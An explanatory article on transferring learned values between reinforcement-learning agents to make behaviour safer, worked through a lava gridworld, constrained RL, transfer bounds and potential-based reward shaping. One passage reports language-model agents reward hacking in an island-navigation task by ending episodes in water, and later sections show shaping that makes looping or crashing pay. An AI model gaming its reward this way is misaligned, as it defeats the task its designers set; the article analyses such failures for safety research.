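# Passing learned values between reinforcement-learning agents to make behaviour safer in new tasks

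## What a trained agent knows, and what counts as safer behaviour

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Most agents learn to estimate how well things will go from each situation, and some also estimate how badly things could go. An engineer can give these estimates to a second agent facing a related task, so that it does not have to learn from scratch.

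Passing learned values between agents is a form of transfer learning. One agent, the advisor, has trained on a source task, and another, the learner, acts in a target task. (Some papers call the advisor a teacher, expert or guide, and the learner a student.) The usual aim is faster learning. *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas, 2017) describes transfer as a way to use less data where interaction with the world is slow or costly. Fewer papers study whether the learner also does less harm. An agent can learn faster without becoming safer, and "safer" has several meanings that can conflict.

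### States, actions and values

Researchers usually model a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. A policy gives the probability of taking each action in each state.

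A grid of fifteen cells is enough to show these parts at work:

```
top       .   .   .   .   .
middle    .   ~   ~   ~   .
bottom    S   L   L   L   G
```

The agent starts at S and moves one cell up, down, left or right. Each move subtracts 1 from its reward, and entering the goal, G, adds 50. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) uses the same figures in its suite of small test environments. Entering a lava cell, L, ends the episode (one run from start to finish) without a bonus. Each move from a slippery cell, marked ~, has a 1% chance of sliding the agent down into the lava. An episode stops after 100 moves if the agent has reached neither the goal nor lava.

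The return is the discounted sum of rewards from a given moment on. With γ = 0.9, a bonus of 50 on the sixth move adds 50 × 0.9⁵, or about 29.5, to the return from the first move. With γ = 1, it adds the full 50. Leike and colleagues did not discount rewards in their environments, and the sums below also use γ = 1.

Two routes make sense. The edge route goes up one cell, along the middle row and down to the goal. It takes six moves and returns 44 if the agent does not slip. The detour uses the top row, takes eight moves and always returns 42. The value function V gives the expected return from a state under a given policy. Allowing for slips, V at S is 42.57 for the edge route and 42 for the detour. An agent that maximises expected return therefore takes the edge route beside the lava, and about 3% of its episodes end in the lava.

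The function Q gives the expected return from taking a particular action in a state and following the policy afterwards. The Bellman equation ties each Q to the next one:

Q(s, a) = E[R] + γ E[Q(S′, A′)]

R is the immediate reward, S′ and A′ are the next state and action, and E is the average over random outcomes. In the last slippery cell, moving right gives a reward of −1. With probability 0.99 the agent arrives above the goal, where the remaining return is 49, and with probability 0.01 it falls and receives no further reward. So Q = −1 + 0.99 × 49 = 47.51. Repeating this calculation backwards along the path gives the 42.57 at S. An agent that does not know the slip probability uses samples from experience instead of the averages, and adjusts its estimates slightly after every move.

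### The spread behind the average

No episode ever returns 47.51 from that last slippery cell. The agent gets 48 ninety-nine times in a hundred and −1 the other time. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, keep the whole return, a random quantity Z, in place of its mean:

Z(s, a) =ᴰ R + γ Z(S′, A′)

The sign =ᴰ means that both sides have the same probability distribution. The equation is the one for Q without the averages. Randomness comes from the reward, the next state and action, and the return that follows them. For the edge route from S, the return is 44 with probability 0.97, and −3, −4 or −5 with probability of about 0.01 each. Q is the mean of this distribution, and knowing Q is not enough to recover the distribution.

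Bellemare and colleagues stress that the spread of the return distribution Z reflects randomness in the agent's interaction with its environment, not uncertainty about the environment itself. If an advisor has never seen the lava move, its distribution will be just as narrow when the lava first moves. They also show that all optimal policies share the same Q but can have different return distributions, so two advisors that are both optimal on average can pass on quite different information about risk.

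Learning the return distribution does not make an agent cautious. Bellemare and colleagues' algorithm still picks the action with the highest mean return. Leike and colleagues tested Rainbow, an agent that learns a return distribution, and found that it struggled to reach the best return in environments that test robustness. To act on the spread of returns, an agent also needs a risk measure, a rule that turns the distribution into one number, for example by weighting bad outcomes more heavily.

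### Counting harm apart from reward

In the grid, wandering is penalised more than falling into lava early. A fall on the third move returns −3, while wandering for the full 100 moves returns −100. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes the same problem in language models trained on Leike and colleagues' island navigation environment, where a robot must reach a goal without entering the water. The smaller models mistook water tiles for the goal, probably because both end the episode. Training then reinforced the error, since ending the episode quickly in the water incurred fewer step penalties than wandering. A model with 14 billion parameters reached the goal reliably in one training run, but not in others.

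A larger penalty for water might have cured that case, though someone would have had to guess how large. The more common approach in safe reinforcement learning keeps harm in a separate signal, the cost, and sets a limit on it. Kushwaha and colleagues state the constrained problem as

maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d

where rₜ and cₜ are the reward and cost at step t, and d is the limit. Let lava carry a cost of 1 and every other cell a cost of 0. The edge route then has an expected cost of 0.0297, the detour has none, and a limit of 0.01 rules out an agent that always takes the edge.

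One standard solution subtracts λ times the cost from the reward, and raises λ while the agent exceeds the limit. Kushwaha and colleagues interpret λ as the penalty for a violation. In the grid, the two routes score equally when the penalty is about 19.3 per fall, and the detour scores higher when the penalty is larger. The best policy under a limit may also be random. With d = 0.01, the agent does best by taking the edge route in about a third of its episodes, which brings its cost exactly to the limit.

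That last result may look odd for a safety rule, but it follows from putting the limit on an average. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven forms of constraint that researchers use. Some cap the expected total cost, as above. Another caps the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. The strictest must hold with probability one, either for the total cost or for the cost at every step. With a limit of zero, a constraint of this kind would forbid the edge route. A claim that an agent "satisfies its safety constraint" therefore means little unless we know which form the constraint takes.

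### Why start from another agent's experience

An agent that starts with no knowledge learns about danger by encountering it. For example, it has to slip on a cell to learn that the cell is slippery. Even after ten slips, which take about a thousand moves from such cells, its estimate of the slip rate is typically off by about a third. Common exploration rules add to the risk because they try actions at random, and Leike and colleagues point out that random exploration does not guarantee safety.

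Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, tested this with simulated robots that had to reach targets while avoiding hazards. Two constrained algorithms that started from scratch exceeded the cost limit early in training in all three environments. Both later learned safe policies in the two easier environments, but neither did in the hardest, which had eight hazards in new positions each episode. One version of the team's own method, which used a guide previously trained on the cost signal alone, stayed within the limit throughout training in the target task.

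The guide still causes accidents while it learns, but in a simulator or laboratory where violations are acceptable. Yang and colleagues leave this training out of their evaluation. Transfer helps only if the lessons of the source task still hold in the target task. In these experiments, agents that began with a pre-trained policy and simply carried on learning were no safer for it, and Yang and colleagues report that the pre-training may have hurt.

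### What an advisor can hand over

Advice comes in several forms, and each assumes that the advisor and the learner have something in common. The table shows the values of an advisor that takes the edge route.

| Form of advice | Example from the lava grid | What the learner must share with the advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Single action | "Up" at S | Names for the actions, and a state that the advisor can recognise |
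| Whole policy | An action for every cell | The actions, and the same description of states or a map between the two descriptions |
| V | 42.57 at S | States, reward scale and discount; the learner also needs its own way to predict where an action leads |
| Q | 47.51 for "right" at the last slippery cell | The same as for V, plus the actions, but no way to predict outcomes |
| Return distribution | 48 with probability 0.99, −1 with probability 0.01 | The same as for Q; the risk measure may differ |
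| Danger estimate | 0.01 for "right" and 1 for "down" at the last slippery cell | The actions, the hazards and the definition of failure; the goal may differ |
| Successor features | 5.94 moves, 0.97 goals and 0.03 falls expected from S | The features counted and the way the world responds to actions; the reward per feature may differ |

Agents need the least in common when they pass on single actions. Fachantidis and colleagues call action the only prominent unit of knowledge that all agents share, including human players. Yet an advisor usually picks the action with its own highest Q, and that number is right only if the learner goes on to follow the advisor's policy. In their example, a person who plays Pac-Man for short-term survival takes advice from a far-sighted program, and a move that helps only as part of a long plan can leave the player worse off. In the lava grid, suppose the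 learner accepts the edge route but still makes one move in ten at random. Its chance of falling rises from about 3 in 100 to about 1 in 10, though the advisor's figures were correct for the advisor. The same condition applies to Q, return distributions and danger estimates, because each describes what happens under a particular policy.

For a whole policy, Yang and colleagues prove that safety in the source task guarantees safety in the target task under three conditions. Both tasks must have the same actions. The map from the learner's states to the guide's must merge only states that have the same expected cost, whatever policy the agent follows. The source task's cost limit must be no higher than the target's. None of these conditions involves the reward, so one guide can serve learners with different goals.

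A small change to the task can break such conditions. Leike and colleagues train an agent on a lava lake with a bridge, then test it with the bridge one cell higher or lower. In a similar change to the small grid, the three lava cells move up one row, and the cells above them in the top row become slippery. The edge route now leads into lava on the second move. The old detour runs along the slippery row and carries the same 3% risk the edge route used to carry. The best route is now straight along the bottom, through cells that every advisor from the source task learned to avoid.

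A return distribution gives the learner more information than an average does. In *Distributional Reward Shaping*, Gimelfarb, Sanner and Lee suggest using it to convey danger or uncertainty, including to an agent that measures risk differently from the advisor. They also imagine a doctor who describes the possible outcomes of a treatment, which a single expected value would not show separately.

Successor features are expected discounted counts of whatever the reward depends on, under a given policy. A learner can use them to re-evaluate old experience under a new reward without running new episodes. If a new task subtracts 50 for each fall, the value of the edge route drops to about 41.1, and the detour, still at 42, becomes the better choice. This works only for things the advisor counted, so if it had never counted falls, the learner couldn't account for the new penalty.

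### Three meanings of "safer"

A safer learner may be one that fails less often during training, one that fails less often afterwards, or one whose worst episodes are less bad, regardless of its average performance. *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) separates "safe learning", in which every policy used during training must meet the constraints, from "safe execution", in which the final policy must meet them. Leike and colleagues require safe learning in island navigation, where the robot must keep clear of the water even during training.

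It is easy to improve safety during training at the expense of safety afterwards, or the reverse. Suppose an advisor steers every move and keeps a learner on the top row of the original grid. The learner never falls into the lava during training, but it collects no experience of the slippery cells, so its estimates there are guesses when the advisor leaves. Yang and colleagues found something similar when they tested parts of their method separately. When the guide collected all the training data, training stayed safe but the student did not learn a safe optimal policy of its own. The student did end up safe when it collected all the data itself, but it broke the safety limit early in training. Their full method lets the student act until the first unsafe event of an episode and then gives the guide control. Some harm is still possible, because the limit applies to the expected cost of an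 episode and allows a few unsafe actions.

Failure rates also depend on what counts as a failure. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019) tests agents on small lava grids not seen in training, and separately reports the share of grids solved and the share that end in lava. A single success rate would not distinguish running out of time, which the paper treats as an acceptable failure, from entering the lava, which it does not.

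An agent can have lower failure rates both during and after training and still have a worse tail of outcomes. One common measure of the tail is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over a fixed share of the worst outcomes, here the worst 2%. A learner might avoid lava so strongly that it never falls in, during training or after, but pace the top row until time runs out in 2% of episodes. Its worst 2% of returns average −100, compared with about −4.5 for an agent on the edge route, so its tail is far worse by return. Its tail is better by cost, counted here as falls into lava, because the other agent falls in during every one of its worst 2% of episodes.

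## Judging whether two tasks are close enough

An advisor's values describe the source task, so how wrong they are in the target task depends on what has changed. The table lists changes to the original lava grid, made one at a time. In the original grid, with γ = 1, V at S was 42.57 for the edge route and 42 for the detour.

| What differs | Change to the grid | Effect on the advisor's values |
|---|---|---|
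| Reward | The goal adds 40 instead of 50 | V at S drops to 32.87 for the edge route and 32 for the detour; the order stays the same |
| Cost | Entering a slippery cell also has a cost of 1 | V and Q stay the same, but the edge route's expected cost rises from 0.03 to 3 |
| Dynamics | The slip probability is 2% instead of 1% | V at S drops to 41.18 for the edge route, below the detour; falls rise from 3% to 5.9% of episodes |
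| States or sensors | The learner cannot tell slippery cells from dry ones | One reading now covers cells with different values, so the learner cannot look up the right one |
| Actions | The learner can also move diagonally | The advisor has no Q for diagonal moves, and its Q for some old moves is too low because shorter routes exist |
| Discount | γ is 0.9 instead of 1 | V at S drops to 24.0 for the edge route and 18.2 for the detour; the penalty per fall that makes the detour better rises from about 19 to about 266 |

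An engineer who compares only rewards would miss the change in cost. The dynamics change by only one percentage point, but that is enough to make the detour the better route, and the advisor still recommends the edge.

### How far the values can move

Suppose two tasks differ only in their rewards, by at most d for any action in any state. If the same policy runs in both, the rewards at each step differ by at most d, so the returns differ by at most

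d + γd + γ²d + … = d / (1 − γ)

The value of the source task's best policy is therefore at most d/(1 − γ) lower in the target task, and the target's optimal value is at least as high as that policy's value there. The same argument holds with the tasks swapped, so the two optimal values differ by at most d/(1 − γ).

Reusing the old policy can lose up to 2d/(1 − γ). The old policy's value may be up to d/(1 − γ) higher in the source task than in the target, and the value of the target's best policy may be lower in the source task by the same amount. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) uses this argument for any mismatch between a model and the real task.

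With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, returns lie between 0 and 100. A reward gap of 0.1 between the tasks can shift values by 10 and leave the old policy's return 20 below the best possible in the target task. In one example close to that limit, two actions lead back to the same state and earn rewards of 0.501 and 0.5 in the source task, but 0.401 and 0.6 in the target. An advisor that keeps choosing the first action loses 0.199 at every step, or 19.9 in total after discounting.

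For dynamics, let e be the largest total variation distance between the two tasks' next-state probabilities, which is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. With rewards between 0 and Rmax, every value lies between 0 and Rmax/(1 − γ). Moving a share e from the best next state to the worst changes the expected next value by at most e × Rmax/(1 − γ), and this counts γ times as much because it comes one step later. The same error can recur at every step, which brings in another factor of 1/(1 − γ):

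|V₁ − V₂| ≤ γ e Rmax / (1 − γ)²

V₁ and V₂ are the values of one fixed policy in the two tasks. Researchers call this result the simulation lemma. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) gives a version for tasks whose rewards also differ, which adds d/(1 − γ) to the bound. With γ = 0.99 and e = 0.01, the simulation lemma bounds the shift in value at 99 out of a possible 100, which is too loose to be useful.

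Part of that 99 comes from overcounting. Lobel and Parr point out that the usual proof adds another 1% of misplaced probability at every step, so the total soon exceeds 100%. They instead track the share of probability on which the two tasks still agree, which is at least (1 − e)ᵗ after t steps. This lowers the bound to about 49.7, and they show with a two-state example that it cannot go lower. In one task, the agent stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 at each step. In the other, it has a 1% chance at each step of moving permanently to a state that gives no reward, which reduces its value from 100 to about 50.3. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from Lobel and Parr's work that improvements must come from how engineers train simulators, since sharper analysis can add little.

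The same bounds apply to harm if cost replaces reward. If the state that gives 0 reward is a crash, a policy that never crashes in the source task crashes within 100 steps in 63% of episodes in the target task.

### Why danger is the hard case

A grid of 100 by 100 cells with four moves per cell has 40,000 pairs of state and action. The target task adds one trap, away from the walls, that subtracts 50 from the reward whenever the agent steps on it. Four of the pairs lead into the trap, so the largest reward gap between the two tasks is 50, but the average over all pairs is 0.005.

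With γ = 0.99, the largest gap gives a bound of 5,000 on the shift in values. The formula does not hold for plain averages, so the 0.5 it gives for the average gap is not a valid bound. The advisor's Q for stepping onto the trap is too high by at least 50. A few cells away, its Q-values may be almost right, because the agent can walk around the trap. The errors are largest where the learner most needs good advice, and spot checks will probably miss them. A test of 1,000 random pairs has less than a 10% chance of including any of the four.

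*Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a form of the simulation lemma that uses a valid average, weighting the gap in dynamics at each state and action by how often the policy takes that action in that state. The same weighting works for rewards. The weighted gap is large if the advisor's route crosses the trap. If the route never goes there, the weighted gap is zero and the advisor's policy is as safe as before. But this covers only the advisor's route, not the cells that a learner visits while exploring.

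### Measuring the distance between tasks

Total variation ignores where the probability goes. A 1% chance of sliding onto a dry cell and a 1% chance of sliding into lava count as equally large changes. Bisimulation distances take the consequences into account. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, introduced them for states within one task, and Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes*, extend them to two tasks. For action a in source state s and action a′ in target state s′, the distance is

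|R₁(s, a) − R₂(s′, a′)| + γ W(P₁, P₂)

P₁ and P₂ are the distributions of next states. W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, where each movement is the amount of probability moved times the distance between the two states. Because W depends on the same state distances being calculated, the calculation starts with all distances at zero and updates them repeatedly until they settle. To compare two states, the calculation matches each action with its closest counterpart and uses the worst match.

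The optimal values of two states then differ by at most the distance between them. Tao and colleagues also limit the loss from transferring a policy. If each action maps to its closest counterpart, the loss is at most

(2 × largest distance + (1 + γ) × advisor's shortfall) / (1 − γ)

where the largest distance is between any target state and its source counterpart, and the shortfall is how far the advisor falls below the optimum in its own task. With γ = 0.99, the multipliers are 200 and 199. Guaranteeing a loss below 10 out of 100 requires every distance to be below 0.05, even with a perfect advisor. If the advisor falls short by 0.05, the guarantee weakens by another 10.

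The guarantee may be too pessimistic. Tao and colleagues tested it on random tasks with 20 states and 5 actions, running 100 trials for each of three discounts up to 0.9. The loss never exceeded twice the largest distance, a limit that omits the guarantee's division by 1 − γ. They have not proved that this smaller limit holds in general, but if it does, the multiplier of 200 would shrink to 2.

Computing these distances is difficult for large tasks, because each round solves a transport problem for many pairs of states and actions. *MICo* (2021) adds that estimates from samples are generally biased, and that the distance may be uninformative about policies that are not optimal. Tao and colleagues address the last problem with a version for a fixed policy. For fifteen states, γ = 0.99 and rewards up to 1, their formula still requires about 41 billion samples of every action in every state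 to keep the error below 1 with 95% confidence. This is a worst-case figure, and far fewer may be enough in practice.

The samples also have to include the dangerous actions. Measuring the distance at the edge of the lava requires stepping into it, which in the real target task causes the harm that the transfer was meant to prevent. Tao and colleagues' practical algorithm keeps only target states with enough data, so if operators have carefully avoided a hazard, it is likely to drop the states around that hazard.

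Lecarpentier, Abel and colleagues (2020), in *Lipschitz Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, do not require full knowledge of either task. They prove that the optimal Q changes by no more than a local distance d between the tasks, a property that mathematicians call Lipschitz continuity:

d(s, a) = D(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max d(s′, a′)

D is the gap in rewards and dynamics for this action in this state, T is the probability of each next state s′, and the maximum is over the next action a′. Where data are missing, the method assumes the largest possible gap. The old Q plus the distance is an upper limit on the action's value in the new task. The learner picks the action with the highest limit.

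In an 11-by-11 grid where tasks differed in slip probability and goal rewards, the method sped up learning from the second task onward. Lecarpentier and colleagues prove that their upper limit on the samples needed is no worse than the limit for learning from scratch, so they say the method avoids negative transfer. This protects against slower learning but does not prevent accidents. In their experiments, the learner did well for the first few episodes, then explored unknown regions, earned little there and did not return to them. If such a region contained lava, a single visit would cause an accident.

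The worst-case gap is also very large. With γ = 0.99, it is 199, almost twice the highest possible return. Lecarpentier and colleagues therefore let the engineer supply a smaller limit on how much tasks can differ. Smaller limits led to faster learning. But a limit of 0.1 effectively assumes that the target task contains no serious new trap, and the guarantee fails if that assumption is wrong.

### When the actions differ

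Bisimulation can also match actions. *ExTra* (2019) describes a method by Castro and Precup that finds the closest source state for each target state, looks up the best action there, and picks the target action most similar to it. Only the best actions transfer, so the learner gets no information about which actions to avoid. Tao and colleagues' loss limit also requires that a single action map give the closest match in every state, according to *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025), the conference version of their work. For example, if "brake" on one vehicle corresponds to "brake" on another when the road is dry, it must still do so on ice.

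In *Transfer Reinforcement Learning for Differing Action Spaces via Q-Network Representations*, Beck, Rajasekharan and Tran (2022) removed some of the learner's actions and gave it extra reward based on how closely its situation resembled high-value moments in the advisor's episodes. On a pendulum that the learner could push in only one direction, this brought no clear gain over learning from scratch. On a two-link arm where the learner could no longer choose to apply no force, learning seemed faster, but results varied widely across five runs. When actions come from a fixed list, the method's score depends only on the state, so a harmless action and a fatal one get the same score in the same state. Beck and colleagues did not test learners with additional actions.

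Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Domain Policy Optimization via Bellman Consistency and Hybrid Critics*, learn maps from the learner's states and actions to the advisor's. They choose the maps φ and ψ that make the advisor's Q fit the Bellman equation as closely as possible on the learner's own data. The remaining error is

|Q(φ(s), ψ(a)) − r − γ E[Q(φ(s′), ψ(a′))]|

where r is the target reward. A small error suggests that the advisor's values suit the target task, and the method then gives them more weight. Across five pairs of tasks, including transfer between two robot arms, the learner needed between 44% and 73% as many steps to reach a set score as an agent starting from scratch.

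Whether an advisor's values are useful can depend on how states and actions are mapped between the two tasks. In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot had learned to walk forwards, and the learner had to walk backwards. When states and actions were left as they were, the advisor's values favoured the wrong direction, and the method gave them little weight. The same values became useful with learned maps, which let the method use the robot's front-to-back symmetry.

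The test has a serious safety gap because it averages the error over situations the learner has already met, which leaves out any hazard the learner has not yet met. Chen and colleagues prove a limit on the loss, but with γ = 0.99 that limit is at least two million times the average error. Their main results cover learning speed and return, not accidents.

None of these methods guarantees safety when the two tasks have different actions. *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zubia, Simão and Jansen, 2025) trains a guide to cope with changed dynamics, but its proof keeps Yang and colleagues' condition that both tasks have the same actions. *Introspective Action Advising for Interpretable Transfer Learning* (Campbell, Guo and colleagues, 2023) checks state by state whether advice still applies, and assumes that the tasks share both states and actions.

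### What to settle before passing advice

- Write down every difference in reward, cost, dynamics, states, actions and discount. If the discount has changed, recompute the advisor's values instead of rescaling them.
- Estimate the largest gap as well as the average, and put the largest into the bounds. If the result is close to the full range of returns, treat the advice as a hint about where to start.
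- List hazards that exist only in the target task. Withhold the advisor's values for actions that can lead into them.
- Confirm that both tasks count the same events as failures, and that the source task's cost limit is no higher than the target's.
- Check which of the advisor's sensors the learner lacks. If two states look the same to the learner but differ in danger, use the more cautious estimate for both.
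- Find every action without a counterpart, in either direction. A missing "stop" or "brake" needs a replacement before training starts.
- Compare the learner's policy with the one the values describe, including any random exploration.
- Decide where the evidence about the target task will come from. If it has to come from the target task itself, set a limit on accidents before collecting any.

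## Turning the advisor's values into extra reward

If the two tasks pass these checks, the learner still needs a way to use the advisor's values. One way is to build them into its reward. The small task below has a discount of γ = 0.9:

```
short route    A → B → goal
detour         A → C → D → goal
```

The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for any other move. An advisor that has learned this task values A at 0.9, B at 1, C at 0.9 and D at 1.

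Simply giving the learner the advisor's value of every state it enters as extra reward can make looping more rewarding than reaching the goal. If the learner can step back from D to C, it can move between the two forever and collect about 9.5 after discounting, compared with only 1.9 for going to the goal through B.

### Why the extra rewards cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*, solve this by also charging the learner for the state it leaves. Each state s gets a score Φ(s), called its potential. A move from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

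F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential-based shaping. Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted extra rewards are

- first move: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- second move: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- third move: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The positive term in each line cancels the negative term in the next. If the path ends after T moves, the total is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), and if the last potential is zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. That amount depends only on where the path starts, so every policy's total changes by the same amount and the policies keep their order. Researchers call this policy invariance. Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015) note in *Policy Transfer using Reward Shaping* that Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of shaping is guaranteed to leave the task unchanged.

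In the small task, with the advisor's values as potentials, the step from A to B scores 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0, and the step from A to C scores 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.09. All later steps score 0, including the last, where the reward of 1 cancels the potential of 1. The short route therefore totals 0 and the detour −0.09. Without shaping they total 0.9 and 0.81, so shaping lowers both by 0.9, the potential of A. But the shaped learner finds out on its first move that C is the worse choice, whereas an unshaped learner must first reach the goal, and the value must then spread back to A.

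The cancellation happens on every path, so from a given start the whole return distribution moves down by Φ(s₀), and so does its CVaR, the average of the worst outcomes. Shaping therefore cannot turn a policy with a bad tail into one with a good tail. It also doesn't affect a separate cost signal, so the same policies satisfy a cost limit with or without shaping.

### Potentials where an episode ends

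The proof requires the potential to be zero in every state that ends an episode. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that each move's extra reward subtracts the potential added by the previous move, so any potential added by the last move would never be subtracted. They also apply the rule to episodes that stop at a time limit.

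This condition is easy to break when the target task has new hazards. Suppose the target task has a pit one step from A that ends the episode and gives no reward, and that the same cell had a value of 1 in the source task. If the engineer copies that value, stepping into the pit scores 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0, the same as the short route to the goal. With a potential of zero, it scores −0.9. The zeros must come from the target task's own end-of-episode signal, because the advisor's values contain no information about the pit.

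When the advisor's values are positive, the zero potential can speed up learning about danger. In the lava grid, with γ = 1, a fall from the first slippery cell normally scores −1, like any other move. With the values of the edge route as potentials, it scores −1 − 44.57 = −45.57. The learner gets this larger penalty on its first fall, even if it has never reached the goal.

By contrast, negative values reward the learner for ending the episode. In a task where the only reward is a penalty for each step, a state might have a value of −20. Ending the episode from that state gives the learner an extra reward of 20, whether it has reached the goal or crashed.

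### Scoring actions, and potentials that change

An advisor's Q can also serve as the potential. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give potentials to pairs of state and action:

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

The extra rewards now add up to −Φ(s₀, a₀), which depends on the first action. *Shaping Advice in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Ramasubramanian and Poovendran, 2022) gives a correction: the learner must add the potential back when it chooses an action. It takes the action with the highest Q(s, a) + Φ(s, a), where Q is the estimate it learned from shaped rewards.

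Without that correction, an advisor's warning against a step can make the learner prefer it. Suppose entering B carries a penalty of 10 in the target task, so that the step to B is worth −9.1, and an overcautious advisor rates it at −20. The learner's shaped estimate for B settles at −9.1 + 20 = 10.9, while its estimate for C settles at 0 if the advisor rated the detour correctly. A learner that ignores the potential when it chooses will therefore enter B, and a stronger warning would make it prefer B even more.

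*Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) lets the potential change during training. The terms still cancel if the learner, on leaving a state, subtracts the potential the state had when the learner arrived. If B has a potential of 1 when the learner arrives and 0.2 when it leaves, subtracting only 0.2 leaves an extra reward of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, eight times the difference between the two routes.

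Stored experience raises a similar problem, because its shaped rewards were computed with old potentials. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, learn a potential from an AI model's judgements of which of two images is closer to the goal. They recompute the stored shaped rewards every time they retrain the potential. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, says that how fast a potential can change without making learning unstable is still an open question.

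### A head start that experience overwrites

Shaping with a fixed potential Φ is equivalent to starting the learner's Q-values at Φ(s). Wiewiora (2003) proved this in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization Are Equivalent* by comparing two learners with identical experience, one that receives shaping and starts its Q-values at 0, and one that receives no shaping and starts them at Φ(s).

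Q-learning, a standard algorithm, corrects each estimate by a fraction of its error, r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a). If the second learner's estimates are higher by Φ at every state, its error is

r + γ [max Q(s′, ·) + Φ(s′)] − Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

with Q standing for the first learner's estimates. This is the first learner's error too, because its reward is r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Both make the same correction, so the gap remains Φ(s). The gap is also the same for every action in a state, so both learners rank the actions alike.

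An engineer who stores Q in a table can therefore copy the advisor's values into it at the start and skip the shaping. Setting the starting Q-values is harder with a neural network, which is one reason to use shaping instead. Müller and Kudenko note that the two methods are not equivalent when the potential changes.

### What shaping can and cannot make safer

If entering B now carries a penalty of 10 in the target task but the advisor's values are unchanged, the short route returns −9.1 and the detour returns 0.81. With shaping, the returns are −10 and −0.09. The detour is better by 9.91 in both cases, so the bad advice has not changed which policy is best.

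Even with good advice, shaping that preserves the best policies cannot make the best policy safer than the target's reward and cost limits already require. If the target reward leaves out the cost of entering B, the best policy goes through B, even if the advisor's values reflect the danger. Shaping may help a learner reach the best policy within a limited training budget. Otherwise, any gain in safety has to come during learning, when bad advice can also do harm.

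The small task is simple enough that the risk can be calculated. The table gives the chance that a learner ever enters B when the penalty for entering is 10. The learner always takes the action it rates highest, breaks ties at random and does not otherwise explore.

| Potential | Estimates start at 0 | Estimates start at −0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7/8 | 1/2 |
| State values from the source task | 1 | 1 |
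| Correct state values for the target task | 1 | 1/2 |
| Action values from the source task, added back when choosing | 1 | 1 |
| Correct action values for the target task, added back when choosing | 0 | 0 |

An unshaped learner whose estimates start at 0 can avoid B only if it picks the detour three times in a row, because the goal's reward takes three episodes to reach its estimate at A. With shaping from the source task's state values, the first detour scores −0.09, so the learner tries B next and stops only after incurring the penalty of 10.

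Even correct state values do not prevent the accident. The value of B is 1, because the goal is one step away and the learner has already received the penalty by the time it reaches B. At A, state values raise the estimates for both actions equally, so the learner is still equally likely to choose either action first. Correct action values prevent the accident because the step to B has a value of −9.1 before the learner takes it. State values can help the learner avoid a hazard that is further away, for example at the end of a corridor that leads nowhere else. The corridor's entrance then has a low value, and the learner can turn back.

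### Starting estimates and scale

The table also shows how much a small change in the starting estimates can matter. To explain this, Müller and Kudenko derived that the first update raises an estimate only if the shaped reward exceeds (1 − γ) times the starting estimate. They tested this on a 25-by-25 grid with the optimal values as potentials, which should be the best advice that state potentials can give. Learners that started at 1 or −1 still had not converged after 100,000 training steps. Those that started at 0 converged fast but took longer to become stable, because untried actions looked as good as the best ones. By this reasoning, the best starting estimate is slightly below 0.

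Since starting estimates are hard to set in a neural network, Müller and Kudenko shift the potential instead. They add b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every state that does not end an episode, with

b = (1 − γ) × starting estimate − reward per step

In a second grid experiment, where episodes stopped after 250 moves, this shift was the only one tested that led to the best policy within 250,000 steps. It worked reliably when only the goal gave a reward. When each move carried a penalty of 1, some runs converged very quickly and others did not converge.

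The failures occur because the potential is set to zero at the end of an episode. With γ = 0.95, a reward of −1 per move and estimates that start at 0, the shift lowers the other potentials by 20, so the learner gets 20 extra reward whenever an episode ends. Some learners kept returning to the place where an earlier episode had run out of time. A crash that ends the episode would bring the same bonus, so if the original potentials are small, a crash would at first look like a gain despite a penalty of 10.

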